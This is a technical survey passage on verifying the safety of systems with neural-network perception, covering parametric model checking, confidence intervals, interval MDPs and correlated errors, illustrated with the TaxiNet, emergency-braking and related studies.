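Badithela and colleagues built a new chain for every confusion matrix, and in 2021 they left the question of which matrices would meet given requirements to future work. Parametric model checking is one way to answer it. The analyst leaves the error rates in the model as symbols, and the program returns the failure probability as a formula. For the crossing with error rates a and b, the formula is a · b, and for the drone it is q / (p + q). If a Markov chain's transition probabilities are built from the symbols by ordinary arithmetic, the formula is always a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another.

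Daws introduced this approach, which *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) summarises. It treats the chain as a finite automaton and finds a regular expression, or pattern, that describes all paths ending in failure. The drone's pattern is "any number of fruitless passes, then a crash". The program then converts the pattern into a formula by multiplying the probabilities of steps in sequence, adding those of alternatives, and replacing a loop of probability r with 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). For the drone, r = 1 − p − q, so the result is q · 1/(p + q), as before.

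Another way is to solve the equations of ordinary model checking with symbols in place of numbers. Fractions of polynomials then accumulate, and simplifying them takes a lot of computation. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, showed that a long-known variant of Gaussian elimination that avoids fractions can improve existing programs. Solving the equations can still take a lot of computation, but the analyst does it only once. New error rates can then be put into the formula, which is useful for a system that has to check itself while it runs.

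*Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) requires that the numbers inserted into the formula leave the graph of possible transitions unchanged. If p and q are both zero, for example, the drone circles forever and is never lost, but the formula gives 0/0.

The formula's derivative with respect to q is p/(p + q)², and with respect to p it is −q/(p + q)². For the drone with p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, these are 1.09 and −0.012, so lowering the rate of false sightings by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the risk 90 times as much as raising the rate of correct sightings by the same amount.

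One can also solve the formula for the error rate. If the drone may be lost with probability at most t, then

q ≤ p · t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.01, the network with p = 0.9 can have a q of at most 0.0091, so it narrowly fails with its q of 0.01. The network with p = 0.6 can have a q of at most 0.0061, and it passes easily with its q of 0.001. The requirement is therefore a region of permitted pairs (p, q), which no single accuracy figure can express.

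Such regions are harder to find when the model also contains choices. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025) point out in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* that deciding whether any values of the symbols in a Markov decision process meet a bound on a reachability probability is at least NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in every case. The search is easier if the failure probability only rises with each error rate, because the analyst then needs to check only the highest rates.

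### From an aircraft's requirement to a network's

Aviation safety engineers set a limit on how often a dangerous event may occur and divide it among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the event. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses this method to derive an error limit for a neural network that warns pilots of no-entry signs during taxiing. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so a malfunction of the alert counts as minor and may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. When this limit is divided among the components, the sign detector may miss a sign with probability at most 0.0002 per taxi operation.

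The network sees each sign in 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If m is the probability of failure on one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches 0.0002 at about m = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 0.00005. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

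The designer can loosen the requirement on the network by requiring fewer detections for confirmation. With 5 required detections, the formula would allow an m of about 0.17, and with 7, only about 0.08. A more lenient rule would also confirm more signs that aren't there, but the calculation leaves out these false confirmations because Pai analyses only taxi operations in which a sign is present.

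This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that errors on different images are independent. If the network failed on either all 12 images of a sign or none, m = 0.1 would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Testing the requirement also takes many images. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are needed to estimate the error rate to within 0.012, with at most one chance in a thousand of being further off.

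### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Pai's system has a simple structure, so one formula connects the network to the requirement. In larger systems, the components run side by side and the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion combined states. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building this combined model. Its basic rule, which Kwiatkowska and others developed for probabilistic systems, has two premises:

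- M₁ satisfies A.
- M₂ satisfies G whenever A holds.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy G. For example, M₁ could be the camera with its network, M₂ the rest of the car, and G the requirement on the whole car. A is the property the network must have for the proof to work. Both A and G can be bounds on probabilities, and the second premise must hold under every policy that meets A.

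In the crossing example, the car crashes only if the network errs twice in a row. A could therefore bound the probability of this at 0.01, and the rest of the car then satisfies P≤0.01 [ F crash ]. This A doesn't require the two errors to be independent. If the developers retrain the network, they need to recheck only the first premise, which for a neural network normally rests on test data. Perception contracts follow a similar pattern but bound the size of the network's error instead of its probability.

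The rule also works in a chain. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If so, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if the channel does this, a receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Three separate checks establish the 0.7 lower bound for the whole system. The same paper extends the rules to models with symbolic parameters, where each check yields a region of permitted error rates and the conclusion holds where the regions overlap.

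This overlap can be much smaller than the true region. In one of their two-component examples with unknown probabilities p and q, the rule shows that the system is safe for p up to 0.1, whatever the value of q, while analysis of the combined model shows that it is safe for p up to 0.25. A component with p = 0.2 would therefore fail the check even though the system would meet its requirement. The loss comes from the choice of A, which reduces the information about M₁ used to check M₂ to one bound. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) presents an algorithm that builds the assumption automatically, as a small model instead of a formula.

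The components also have to interact only in the ways the model describes. When two of them take a step together, the combined model multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that their outcomes are independent. If fog can blind a camera and a laser sensor at once, the model must include the fog, for instance as an event that both components share. Otherwise, the calculated probability that both sensors fail together will be too low.

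The error rates may themselves be uncertain. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) proved such rules for models in which each probability may lie anywhere in an interval and may change during a run, depending on what has happened so far. They also showed that the rules don't carry over directly if each probability is unknown but fixed. A network with frozen weights in constant surroundings is closer to this fixed case. The version with symbols can be used there, because each symbol keeps one value throughout.

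## Transition probabilities known only within intervals

A network that makes no errors on 100 test images may still have an error rate of several per cent. If its true rate were 3.6%, it would make no errors on 100 independent images about one time in forty. A Markov chain built from the raw counts assigns probability zero to any error that did not occur in the test, so the analysis omits every failure that depends on that error.

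Analysts can avoid this by replacing each measured rate with a range. A standard choice is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose that an event occurs in k of n independent tests, and that the analyst accepts a probability α of ending up with a wrong interval. The lower end L and the upper end U are the solutions of

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed over i from k to n

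Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed over i from 0 to k.

A count of k or more would have probability α/2 if the true probability were L, and a count of k or less would have probability α/2 if it were U. When k = 0, L is 0 and the second equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2. For 100 tests and α = 0.05, this gives U = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036. The confidence level is 1 − α, here 95%, so at least 95% of test sets would produce an interval that contains the true probability.

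In the crossing example, suppose the testers saw 10 errors in 200 images from the approach and 40 in 200 from the late state. The measured rates are 0.05 and 0.2, as before, but the 95% intervals are about [0.024, 0.090] and [0.147, 0.262]. The crash probability is the product of the two rates, so it could be anything from 0.0036 to 0.024. The tests therefore don't show whether the car meets its limit of 0.01.

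Each of these two intervals can be wrong with probability 0.05, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.1. To keep this chance to at most α for m intervals, the analyst gives each one an error probability of α/m. This works whether or not the intervals tend to be wrong together, and the intervals widen slowly as m grows. The upper end of the interval for no errors in 100 tests rises from 3.6% to 7.0% with 34 entries, as in TaxiNet's two tables, and to 12.1% with 10,000 entries.

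### Interval Markov chains and interval MDPs

In an interval Markov chain, the probability of each transition from s to s′ has a lower bound l(s, s′) and an upper bound u(s, s′). The next state may follow any distribution p that satisfies l(s, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, s′) for every s′. An interval MDP has such bounds for each action.

In an interval MDP, a policy picks the action, and then an imagined adversary picks a distribution within the bounds. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game between the two. In its version, the adversary may pick a different distribution each time the system returns to the same state.

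Letting an adversary choose a new probability from the interval at each step can overstate the risk if the network's error rate is fixed. Suppose that a car brakes dangerously if the network reports an obstacle in one image and none in the next, and that the probability r of a report lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With a fixed r, the probability of this sequence is r · (1 − r), which is at most 0.21. The adversary can use 0.3 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, which gives 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27, a valid but looser upper bound.

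Definitions differ on whether a possible transition can have a lower bound of zero. Nazeri and colleagues allow it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) requires a positive lower bound for every possible transition, because the algorithms it uses work only if it is known which transitions exist. The difference can matter when time is unlimited. If a system crashes at each step with a probability in [0, 0.04] and otherwise stays in the same state, the smallest probability of an eventual crash is 0, but raising the lower bound to one in a million makes it 1.

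### Robust value iteration

Ordinary value iteration computes a state's failure probability from those of its successors. Robust value iteration does the same but also searches over the allowed distributions. For the worst case over both kinds of choice, the equation is

x(s) = max over a, and over all allowed p, of Σ p(s′) · x(s′).

The best case takes the minimum over both actions and distributions instead of the maximum. To find a safe controller, a designer minimizes over actions and maximizes over distributions, because the controller can choose its action but not the network's true error rate.

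The worst of the infinitely many allowed distributions is easy to find. The program first assigns each successor its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability in descending order of failure value, raising each successor to its upper bound before moving to the next.

Take a state with three successors:

| Successor | Interval | Failure value | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
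| Crash | [0, 0.04] | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Slow | [0.10, 0.30] | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fine | [0.66, 0.90] | 0 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to assign. In the worst case, 0.04 goes to "crash" and 0.20 to "slow", so the failure probability is 0.04 · 1 + 0.30 · 0.2 = 0.10. In the best case, all 0.24 goes to "fine", and the failure probability is 0.10 · 0.2 = 0.02.

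The intervals also limit one another. If the lower bound for "fine" were 0.70, only 0.20 of the probability would remain to assign. "Slow" could then reach no more than 0.26, and the worst case would fall to 0.092, even though the bounds for "crash" and "slow" would be unchanged.

The program repeats this step for every state until the values settle, as in ordinary value iteration. PRISM and Storm implement the method, according to Nazeri and colleagues.

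### Detection rates that vary within one state

Confidence intervals account for the limited number of tests, but not for averaging within each discrete state, which also affected TaxiNet's position bands. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that if a state covers all distances from 30 to 40 metres, an interval around its average detection rate can exclude the true rate at 30 metres, however many images the testers collect.

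The method addresses both problems for a detector that reports either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". It divides the range of system states into bins and counts how often the detector reports the obstacle in each. It then computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin, whose error probability is α divided by the number of bins.

The last step widens these intervals. The method fits a single logistic curve, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to all the data to estimate how the detection probability changes with the state. If the curve rises or falls by δ within a bin, the method extends that bin's interval by δ at each end.

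The size of the bins matters a good deal. One of the two detectors in the study is synthetic, and its true detection probability at a distance of x metres is

1 / (1 + e^(0.1 · (x − 35))).

This is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, so δ is about 0.24 for a bin between these distances. Even with unlimited data, the resulting interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.74, twice as wide as the true range. For a one-metre bin around 35 metres, δ would be only 0.025. But with ten times as many bins, each has a tenth of the data, so the confidence intervals are about three times as wide. Narrow bins also make the model larger.

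The method combines these intervals with a model of the controller and the car's motion. This model uses nondeterminism wherever rounding to discrete states leaves the next state unclear. The theorem explicitly requires that the model include everything the real controller and car can do, and that δ be at least as large as the true variation of the detection rate in every bin. Under these conditions, with confidence at least 1 − α, the real system's probability of meeting a safety requirement lies between the interval MDP's minimum and maximum probabilities.

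With confidence 1 − α, every bin's first interval contains the average detection rate in that bin. This average lies between the bin's smallest and largest rates, so no rate in the bin is further than δ from it, and the widened interval contains them all. Each step of the real system is then one that the adversary could choose, so the minimum and maximum probabilities over all the adversary's choices enclose the real probability.

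The condition on δ is the weak point, because δ comes from a fitted curve, not a proof. A logistic curve in distance can only rise or only fall, so it would smooth over the dip if a detector did badly in a narrow range of distances, for example because the obstacle filled the picture. Even if the true relation is logistic, the fitted curve may be slightly too flat. Cleaveland and colleagues write that the condition largely held in their experiments, and they leave the theory to future work.

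The method does not use the logistic curve and its confidence intervals directly because, in tests, those intervals did not contain the true rates often enough. They describe uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, and they remain narrow even when no logistic curve fits well.

### The emergency-braking study

In the test case, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must always stay more than 5 metres away from it. The controller computes the time to collision, which is distance divided by speed, and a warning index, which compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance needed to brake. If one of these falls below its threshold, the car brakes lightly, and if both do, it brakes fully. The car brakes only when the detector reports the obstacle, so each missed detection reduces the time available for braking.

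The study compares the full method with three simpler ones. The first enters the measured rates directly into the model, as Badithela and colleagues did in 2023 with a table for each distance. The second uses the Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening them, and the third uses the logistic curve's own intervals. For the synthetic detector, the study also includes a model with the true detection probabilities.

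In the synthetic test, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The full method's interval contained the safety probability observed in simulation at every bin width. Without the widening, it did so only for very small bins. The models with directly measured rates behaved similarly but gave even narrower ranges. The logistic intervals did almost as well as the true probabilities, as expected, since the true curve is itself logistic.

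Cleaveland and colleagues also found that the interval still contained the observed probability when they added only 0.7δ, so the full δ was larger than necessary in this example. They describe their bounds as quite conservative for larger bins.

The more realistic test used the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the neural network YOLO11 as the detector. In 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, the car collected 181,000 labelled images from distances of up to about 210 metres. In another 500 runs, the braking controller was active and the car started at 50 metres and 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability of staying safe. The braking system is clearly poor, but the experiment was meant to test the bounds.

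| Method | Did its range contain the observed safety interval? |
|---|---|
| Measured rates used directly | Never |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals, not widened | Only for small bins |
| Logistic curve's own intervals | Not for small bins |
| Full method | For every bin width tested |

The measured rates failed despite the large number of images. At about 360 images per run, a 5-metre bin would hold some 4,300 images, and sampling error alone should be small if they were independent. They are far from independent, however, because they come from only 500 runs. If all frames of a run within a bin gave the same result, the bin would be as informative as 500 images, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide. The theorem doesn't account for this because the Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent tests. The full method's success in CARLA is therefore partly an experimental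 finding, and the extra width of its intervals may have made up for errors that the theory leaves out. The intervals also apply only to surroundings like those of the test, so a new environment would need its own validation.

### TaxiNet with confidence intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues had earlier tried to put confidence intervals on their results for the taxiing aircraft. They used FACT, a program that combines parametric model checking with statistics. Its inputs are a Markov chain with symbols for the unknown probabilities, a PCTL formula, the test counts and a confidence level. FACT derives an expression for the failure probability, computes intervals for all the symbols from the counts, and searches these intervals for the smallest and largest values of the expression. Because each symbol has a single fixed value, FACT avoids the loose bounds that result when an adversary may change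 the error rate at every step.

This precision takes a lot of computation. Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained intervals at confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99, but the two-hour limit confined them to N = 4, or three movements of the plane. The intervals were narrower for the version of the system with the run-time guard. For the probability of aborting, which is around one in a million, some intervals did not widen when the confidence level rose. They suspect that the optimisation program inside FACT could not handle such small numbers.

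To get even this far, they removed every transition that never occurred in the test data. They acknowledge that each of these transitions should have had its own symbol, with a count of zero. They could compare results with and without these transitions in only one case, the heading limit at N = 3. There, leaving them out changed the interval very little and cut the running time from 141 seconds to 6.

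The removed transitions include some dangerous ones. In 398 images from the far left band, the network never placed the plane to the right of the centre line. If it made this error while the plane was heading left, the controller would go straight or turn left, and the plane would immediately break the position limit or the heading limit. Without this error, the published tables give such a plane a 1.6% chance of breaking a limit in the next step. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 errors in 398 images has an upper bound of 0.9%, and an error rate that high would raise the chance to about 2.5%.

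This omission has little effect on the total for three movements. A hand calculation like the earlier one gives a probability of 0.009 that the plane leaves the taxiway within three movements, and nearly all of this comes from errors on the right-hand side that the network made often in the tests. The omission would matter much more for a network that made hardly any errors in testing. Most of that network's possible risk would come from errors the testers had not yet seen, and an analysis that dropped them would give a very narrow interval close to zero.

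### When the bounds are too loose to use

A conservative analysis can always give the correct but useless answer that the failure probability lies between 0 and 1. Nazeri and colleagues show how much data a useful answer may need. They sought a safe policy for parking a simulated car in a small maze, using only recorded movements and no equations of motion. Their example involves no neural network, but it poses the same difficulty because each cell of the maze contains infinitely many positions and the data cover only some of them.

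They replace the fitted curve with a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how far apart two nearby starting points can end up after one step with the same disturbance. From each recorded movement, they compute a region that must contain the end point for every start in the cell. For the lower bound on the probability of reaching a target cell, they count only the regions that lie entirely inside it, and for the upper bound they count all regions that touch it. The Clopper-Pearson formula then turns both counts into bounds. The guarantee is only as reliable as the constant, which someone must supply or estimate under further assumptions.

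The maze had 144 cells, and the model had 8,199 transitions. Building the model took 200 million recorded movements and 72 minutes, while PRISM found the best policy in under a second. The bounds were vacuous when the method treated each cell as a whole, and became useful only when it divided each cell into four or nine parts for the calculation. With nine parts per cell and 121 possible control inputs, the 200 million movements average roughly 1,300 for each combination of part and input.

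*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves that finer cells do not always help for a common way of building interval MDPs, even with enough data. The paper's method repeatedly divides the state space more finely and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success, until the gap between them is smaller than a chosen ε. The paper shows that the gap eventually closes if the adversary's freedom shrinks to nothing as the cells do. Interval MDPs computed from reachable regions don't generally have this property, even when the equations are fully known.

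A simplified example shows why. Suppose a vehicle's next position is equally likely to be in any of ten cells in a row, and the last five are unsafe, so the true failure probability is 0.5. The analyst splits the random disturbance into ten parts of probability 0.1, and each part leads to a region that overlaps two neighbouring cells. No region lies entirely inside one cell, so every lower bound is 0. Two regions touch each cell (ignoring the ends of the row), so every upper bound is 0.2. The adversary can put 0.2 on each of the five unsafe cells, which makes the failure probability 1. With 100 cells and 100 parts, each interval is [0, 0.02], and the adversary can again make the failure probability 1 by putting 0.02 on each of the 50 unsafe cells.

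The intervals omit the information that each part of the disturbance can reach only two particular cells. Set-valued MDPs keep this information by letting the adversary divide the probability of each part only among the cells that part can reach. In the example, the worst case becomes 0.6 with ten cells and 0.51 with a hundred, and it approaches the true value as the cells become finer.

Gracia and Lahijanian tested both kinds of model on a heating system that had to bring the temperature close to 21 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. With the set-valued model, the gap between the bounds fell below 2% after eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 cells. With the interval model, refinement did not improve the result.

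The negative result concerns one way of computing the intervals, and other constructions do converge for simpler kinds of motion. It also doesn't apply directly to the detector in the braking study. That detector has only two outputs, and the probability of a miss is one minus that of a detection, so in each bin an interval for one determines the interval for the other. The problem can still arise in the model of the car's motion, where one cell may lead to many others.

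## Errors that repeat and environments that change

TaxiNet's Markov chain assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones, given the plane's state. But whatever caused one error may still be in view at the next step and cause another. The proof behind the widened intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues relies on the same assumption. A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption can matter.

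Suppose that a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and that the car crashes if it misses five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. Now suppose that most of the misses come from fog. One day in ten is foggy, and the detector then misses 90% of frames. On clear days it misses 1.1%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of a crash is

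0.1 · 0.9⁵ + 0.9 · 0.011⁵ ≈ 0.059,

about 5,900 times as high.

More test images don't help if the testers only count errors. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 frames drawn at random from all days, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate is [0.094, 0.106], and its upper end gives a crash probability of 0.000013 if misses are independent. The interval estimates the average miss rate, but the crash probability also depends on how the misses cluster. Testers could detect the clustering by checking pairs of consecutive frames, since 81% of misses in the fog example are followed by another miss.

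Assuming independence can also make a system look too dangerous. If a single miss in five frames were enough to cause a crash, the probability of a crash would be 0.41 with independent misses but only 0.15 in the foggy version, because most of the misses there fall on a few days.

Clustered misses also make a vote among several frames less effective, as with Pai's no-entry signs. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) models a braking system that reacts to an obstacle only if the network detected it in at least two of the last three frames. Such a vote would cut a 10% miss rate to 2.8% if misses were independent, but only to 9.8% in the fog example.

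### Putting the fog into the model

The most direct remedy is to add the weather to the state. The chain draws "foggy" or "clear" once at the start, keeps it for the whole run, and uses a different miss rate for each. This gives the correct 0.059. The analyst needs test images from each kind of weather, an estimate of how often each occurs, and, if the weather can change during a run, the probabilities of those changes. With ten conditions, TaxiNet's 34 table entries would become 340. The variable also covers only labeled conditions, so an unlabeled one, such as a dirty lens, would still cause repeated errors that the model treats as independent.

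Another remedy is to make the error probability depend on recent errors, which doesn't require knowing their cause. The 2021 braking study uses a detection probability that depends on the distance to the obstacle and the network's last W outputs, on the grounds that weather and similar car positions make consecutive detections resemble each other. In the fog example, a chain that uses the previous frame's output gives a crash probability of 0.1 · 0.811⁴ = 0.043, and one that uses the previous two gives 0.0589, which is almost exact. However, W yes-or-no outputs have 2^W possible histories, and each needs its own measured rate at each distance. Five outputs and 20 distances require 640 rates, and some histories will rarely occur in a test. The test images must also come from continuous runs, since the order of the frames matters.

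If nobody knows how often fog occurs, the analyst can leave the weather nondeterministic, as with the wet road at the crossing. The worst-case probability is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59, ten times the long-run figure. This is the right number to use when deciding whether to drive on a foggy morning.

### One Markov chain for each condition

Watson and colleagues take separate measurements for each condition and do not fix the order in which the conditions occur. An expert lists the conditions, such as bright and dark light, and supplies test images for each. Each set of images gives its own confusion matrix and Markov chain. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed number of steps (20 for TaxiNet).

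The method reduces each scenario to a list b and a table A. The entry b(s) is the probability that a system which starts the scenario in state s fails during it. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that it survives and ends in state s′. For two scenarios in a row, the combined list and table are

b = b₁ + A₁b₂ and A = A₁A₂.

The first formula says that the system either fails in the first scenario, or survives it in some state and fails in the second from there. In a two-state example from the paper, the failure probability is 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. A system that starts in state 1 survives and ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, and in state 2 with probability 0.2. If the scenario occurs twice, the failure probability from state 1 is

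0.2 + 0.6 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, failure means exceeding the position or heading limit. The figures below are worst cases over all starts in which the plane is centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
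| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

Because it uses a single confusion matrix, the pooled model in effect picks the lighting at random at every step, in the proportions of the original dataset. Its average may not be far off. If the light stayed constant within each run and half of all runs were dark, the average of the bright and dark figures would be 0.29. But the pooled model doesn't show that a run in the dark is 18 times as dangerous as one in bright light.

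The separate matrices also help explain the sequence of errors behind most of TaxiNet's two-step risk, in which the network wrongly outputs "heading left" twice in a row. When the plane was centred and straight, the network output "centre, heading left" for 44 bright images and 621 dark ones, and was right on 964 bright images and 499 dark ones. When the plane was centred but heading right, it output "centre, heading left" for one bright image and 23 dark ones. Both errors occur mostly in the dark, so a plane that encounters one is likely to encounter the other.

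Computing the lists and tables for TaxiNet took 80 seconds. After that, analysing any sequence of scenarios takes only a few matrix multiplications. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as one large model.

For conditions in an unknown order, Watson and colleagues prove a further rule. Suppose there is a set of starting distributions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and suppose that a system which survives is again described by a distribution in this set. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

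1 − (1 − ε)^k.

To find such a set, they choose an ε and take all distributions for which every scenario's failure probability is at most ε. A solver then checks whether the distribution of cases that haven't failed stays in the set. If it doesn't, they try a larger ε. For bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, so the probability of a failure within ten scenarios is at most 0.096. For bright and dark light in any order, they use ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 0.84 after only five scenarios.

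The bound can be far from the true value. In a second study, a simulated model race car estimates its position from 21 laser distances, and the "conditions" are left turns, right turns and straight pieces of track. From a well-centred start, the car fails within four right turns with probability 0.069. The rule for right turns and straight pieces in any order needs ε = 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.43 on the probability of failure over four pieces. The two figures assume different starting conditions, but Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't tight. The study also showed that the car fails within four left turns with probability 0.338, much higher than for four right turns.

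The network's modeled estimate still depends only on the condition and the discrete state, so the model does not account for a shadow that causes errors for several steps in bright light. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

### Asking whether an old model still holds

A separate chain for each condition requires data from each condition. A developer who takes a robot to a new city has a model from the old city and perhaps a few new images. Peper and colleagues keep the old model and compute the probability that the new surroundings fit it.

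The first step is to build an interval MDP from data collected in the original environment E, with a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each state. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that these intervals allow, written 1 − β. This bound applies to every environment whose true probabilities all lie inside the intervals, but it remains to determine whether the new environment E′ is one of them.

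To answer it they use Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about unknown quantities by a probability distribution and updates it as data arrive. For a state in which the network can give K different estimates, the unknown quantities are K probabilities p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1. Before any data, every combination counts as equally plausible. This is the Dirichlet distribution with all K parameters equal to 1. If estimate i occurs nᵢ times in the new data, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters

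1 + n₁, 1 + n₂, …, 1 + n_K.

To calculate the state's conformance confidence, a program draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior and finds the share of sets whose probabilities all lie inside the old intervals.

Suppose the old interval for a detector's miss rate in some state is [0.05, 0.15]. If the detector misses 10 of 100 new images, the confidence that the miss rate is still in this interval is 0.89. If it misses 1 of 10, the measured rate is the same, but the confidence is only 0.41 because ten images provide little evidence. If it misses 30 of 100, the confidence is practically zero. Low confidence can therefore mean that the surroundings have changed or that there isn't enough data.

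The final guarantee combines two probabilities. If the posterior probability that E′ lies inside all the intervals is at least 1 − γ, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the system succeeds in E′ with probability at least 1 − β. Widening the intervals raises 1 − γ but lowers 1 − β, because wider intervals include more environments, some of them worse.

### The waypoint and the mountain car

The first test uses no neural network. A simulated agent must travel from one corner of a square area to within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting the barricades at the far edges. It receives its exact position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker computed a lower bound of 0.6909 on the probability of success from the starting corner.

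They then simulated 1,000 runs in each of several environments. In four datasets from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the median confidence over the states was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten other environments, a constant offset of 2.45 to 3 shifted the waypoint estimates. The success rate fell to between 0.025 and 0.505, and the median confidence was 0.0000 in all ten.

This separation is perfect, but the test was easy. Even the smallest nonzero offset tested made half of the runs fail, which is noticeable without a posterior distribution. The paper leaves out offsets between 0 and 2.45, where a warning would be most useful, because those environments could not be clearly labelled as inside or outside the model.

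The lower bound is also uncertain. For models with tiles of the same size, the paper gives 0.6909, 0.5837 and 0.9998 in different places. Even without a model, the 1,000 successful runs in the original environment show with 99% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.9947. The model is more useful when developers want to check another requirement or starting point without new runs.

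The second test uses the mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. One neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another chooses which way to push. With 100 images for each of 1,008 tiles, the model had about 23,000 transitions, and model checking showed that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991.

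That figure holds for starts such as position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, where the car is already at top speed and about four steps from the goal at 0.45. The result is weak evidence about the rocking phase, in which the car depends on its position estimates for much longer. The validation data came from 50 runs with the same image noise as the original data. The experiment therefore shows how the interval width affects both figures, but not that the method detects a change in a real vision network's input. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, especially for systems with nonlinear motion like this one.

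### One confidence for hundreds of states

The method gives a separate confidence for each state, but the guarantee requires a single confidence, 1 − γ, for the whole model. Peper and colleagues call the minimum over all states the conservative choice, and present their theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method. In practice they recommend the median, because some states have so few new images that the minimum is close to zero even when most of the model fits well.

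The median confidence cannot replace 1 − γ in the theorem, because the proof assumes that all the probabilities in E′ lie inside their intervals at once. With 576 states, the median could be 0.75 even if 287 states had a confidence of zero, and the probability that all the intervals are correct would then be zero.

Even the minimum confidence is higher than the probability that all states fit. The method updates each state's distribution separately, so that probability is the product of the states' confidences. If all 576 states had a confidence of 0.99, the minimum would be 0.99 but the product would be 0.003. For a product of 0.95, each state would need a confidence of about 0.9999, which would require far more data or much wider intervals.

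The original intervals have a similar gap. The published algorithm divides the permitted error probability α among the possible estimates in a state, but not among the states. With α = 0.05 and 576 states, up to about 29 states could have a wrong interval on average.

The product is a strict standard because a system can still succeed if a few probabilities lie slightly outside their intervals in states it rarely visits. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that most affect the verified probability, which would reduce the number of factors in the product. Until then, the median confidence is better used to warn of large changes than as the probability in a guarantee.

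The alarm would also fail to detect a change in how errors cluster, because the validation counts how often each estimate occurs in each state and ignores the order. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames independently in the old environment, and 10% on average in the new one, but mostly on foggy days. With enough images from many different days, the confidence would approach 1, although five misses in a row would be 5,900 times as likely as before. If the states also recorded the last two outputs, the same test would detect the difference, since the miss rate after two misses would have risen from 10% to 90%.

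## Bounding the output error instead of modelling its distribution

An analyst can assume that the network's error never exceeds a certain size, and check whether the rest of the system is safe for every sequence of errors within that limit. If it is, the result holds whether the errors are independent or repeat at every step, because the analysis doesn't need the probability of each sequence.

Suppose that a car is d metres from the centre of its lane and that the network reports d + v, where v is the error. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the reported distance, so the new distance is

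d − 0.5 · (d + v) = 0.5 · d − 0.5 · v.

If |v| ≤ 1 at every step, a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre of it, because the new distance is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The range from −1 to 1 is then an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

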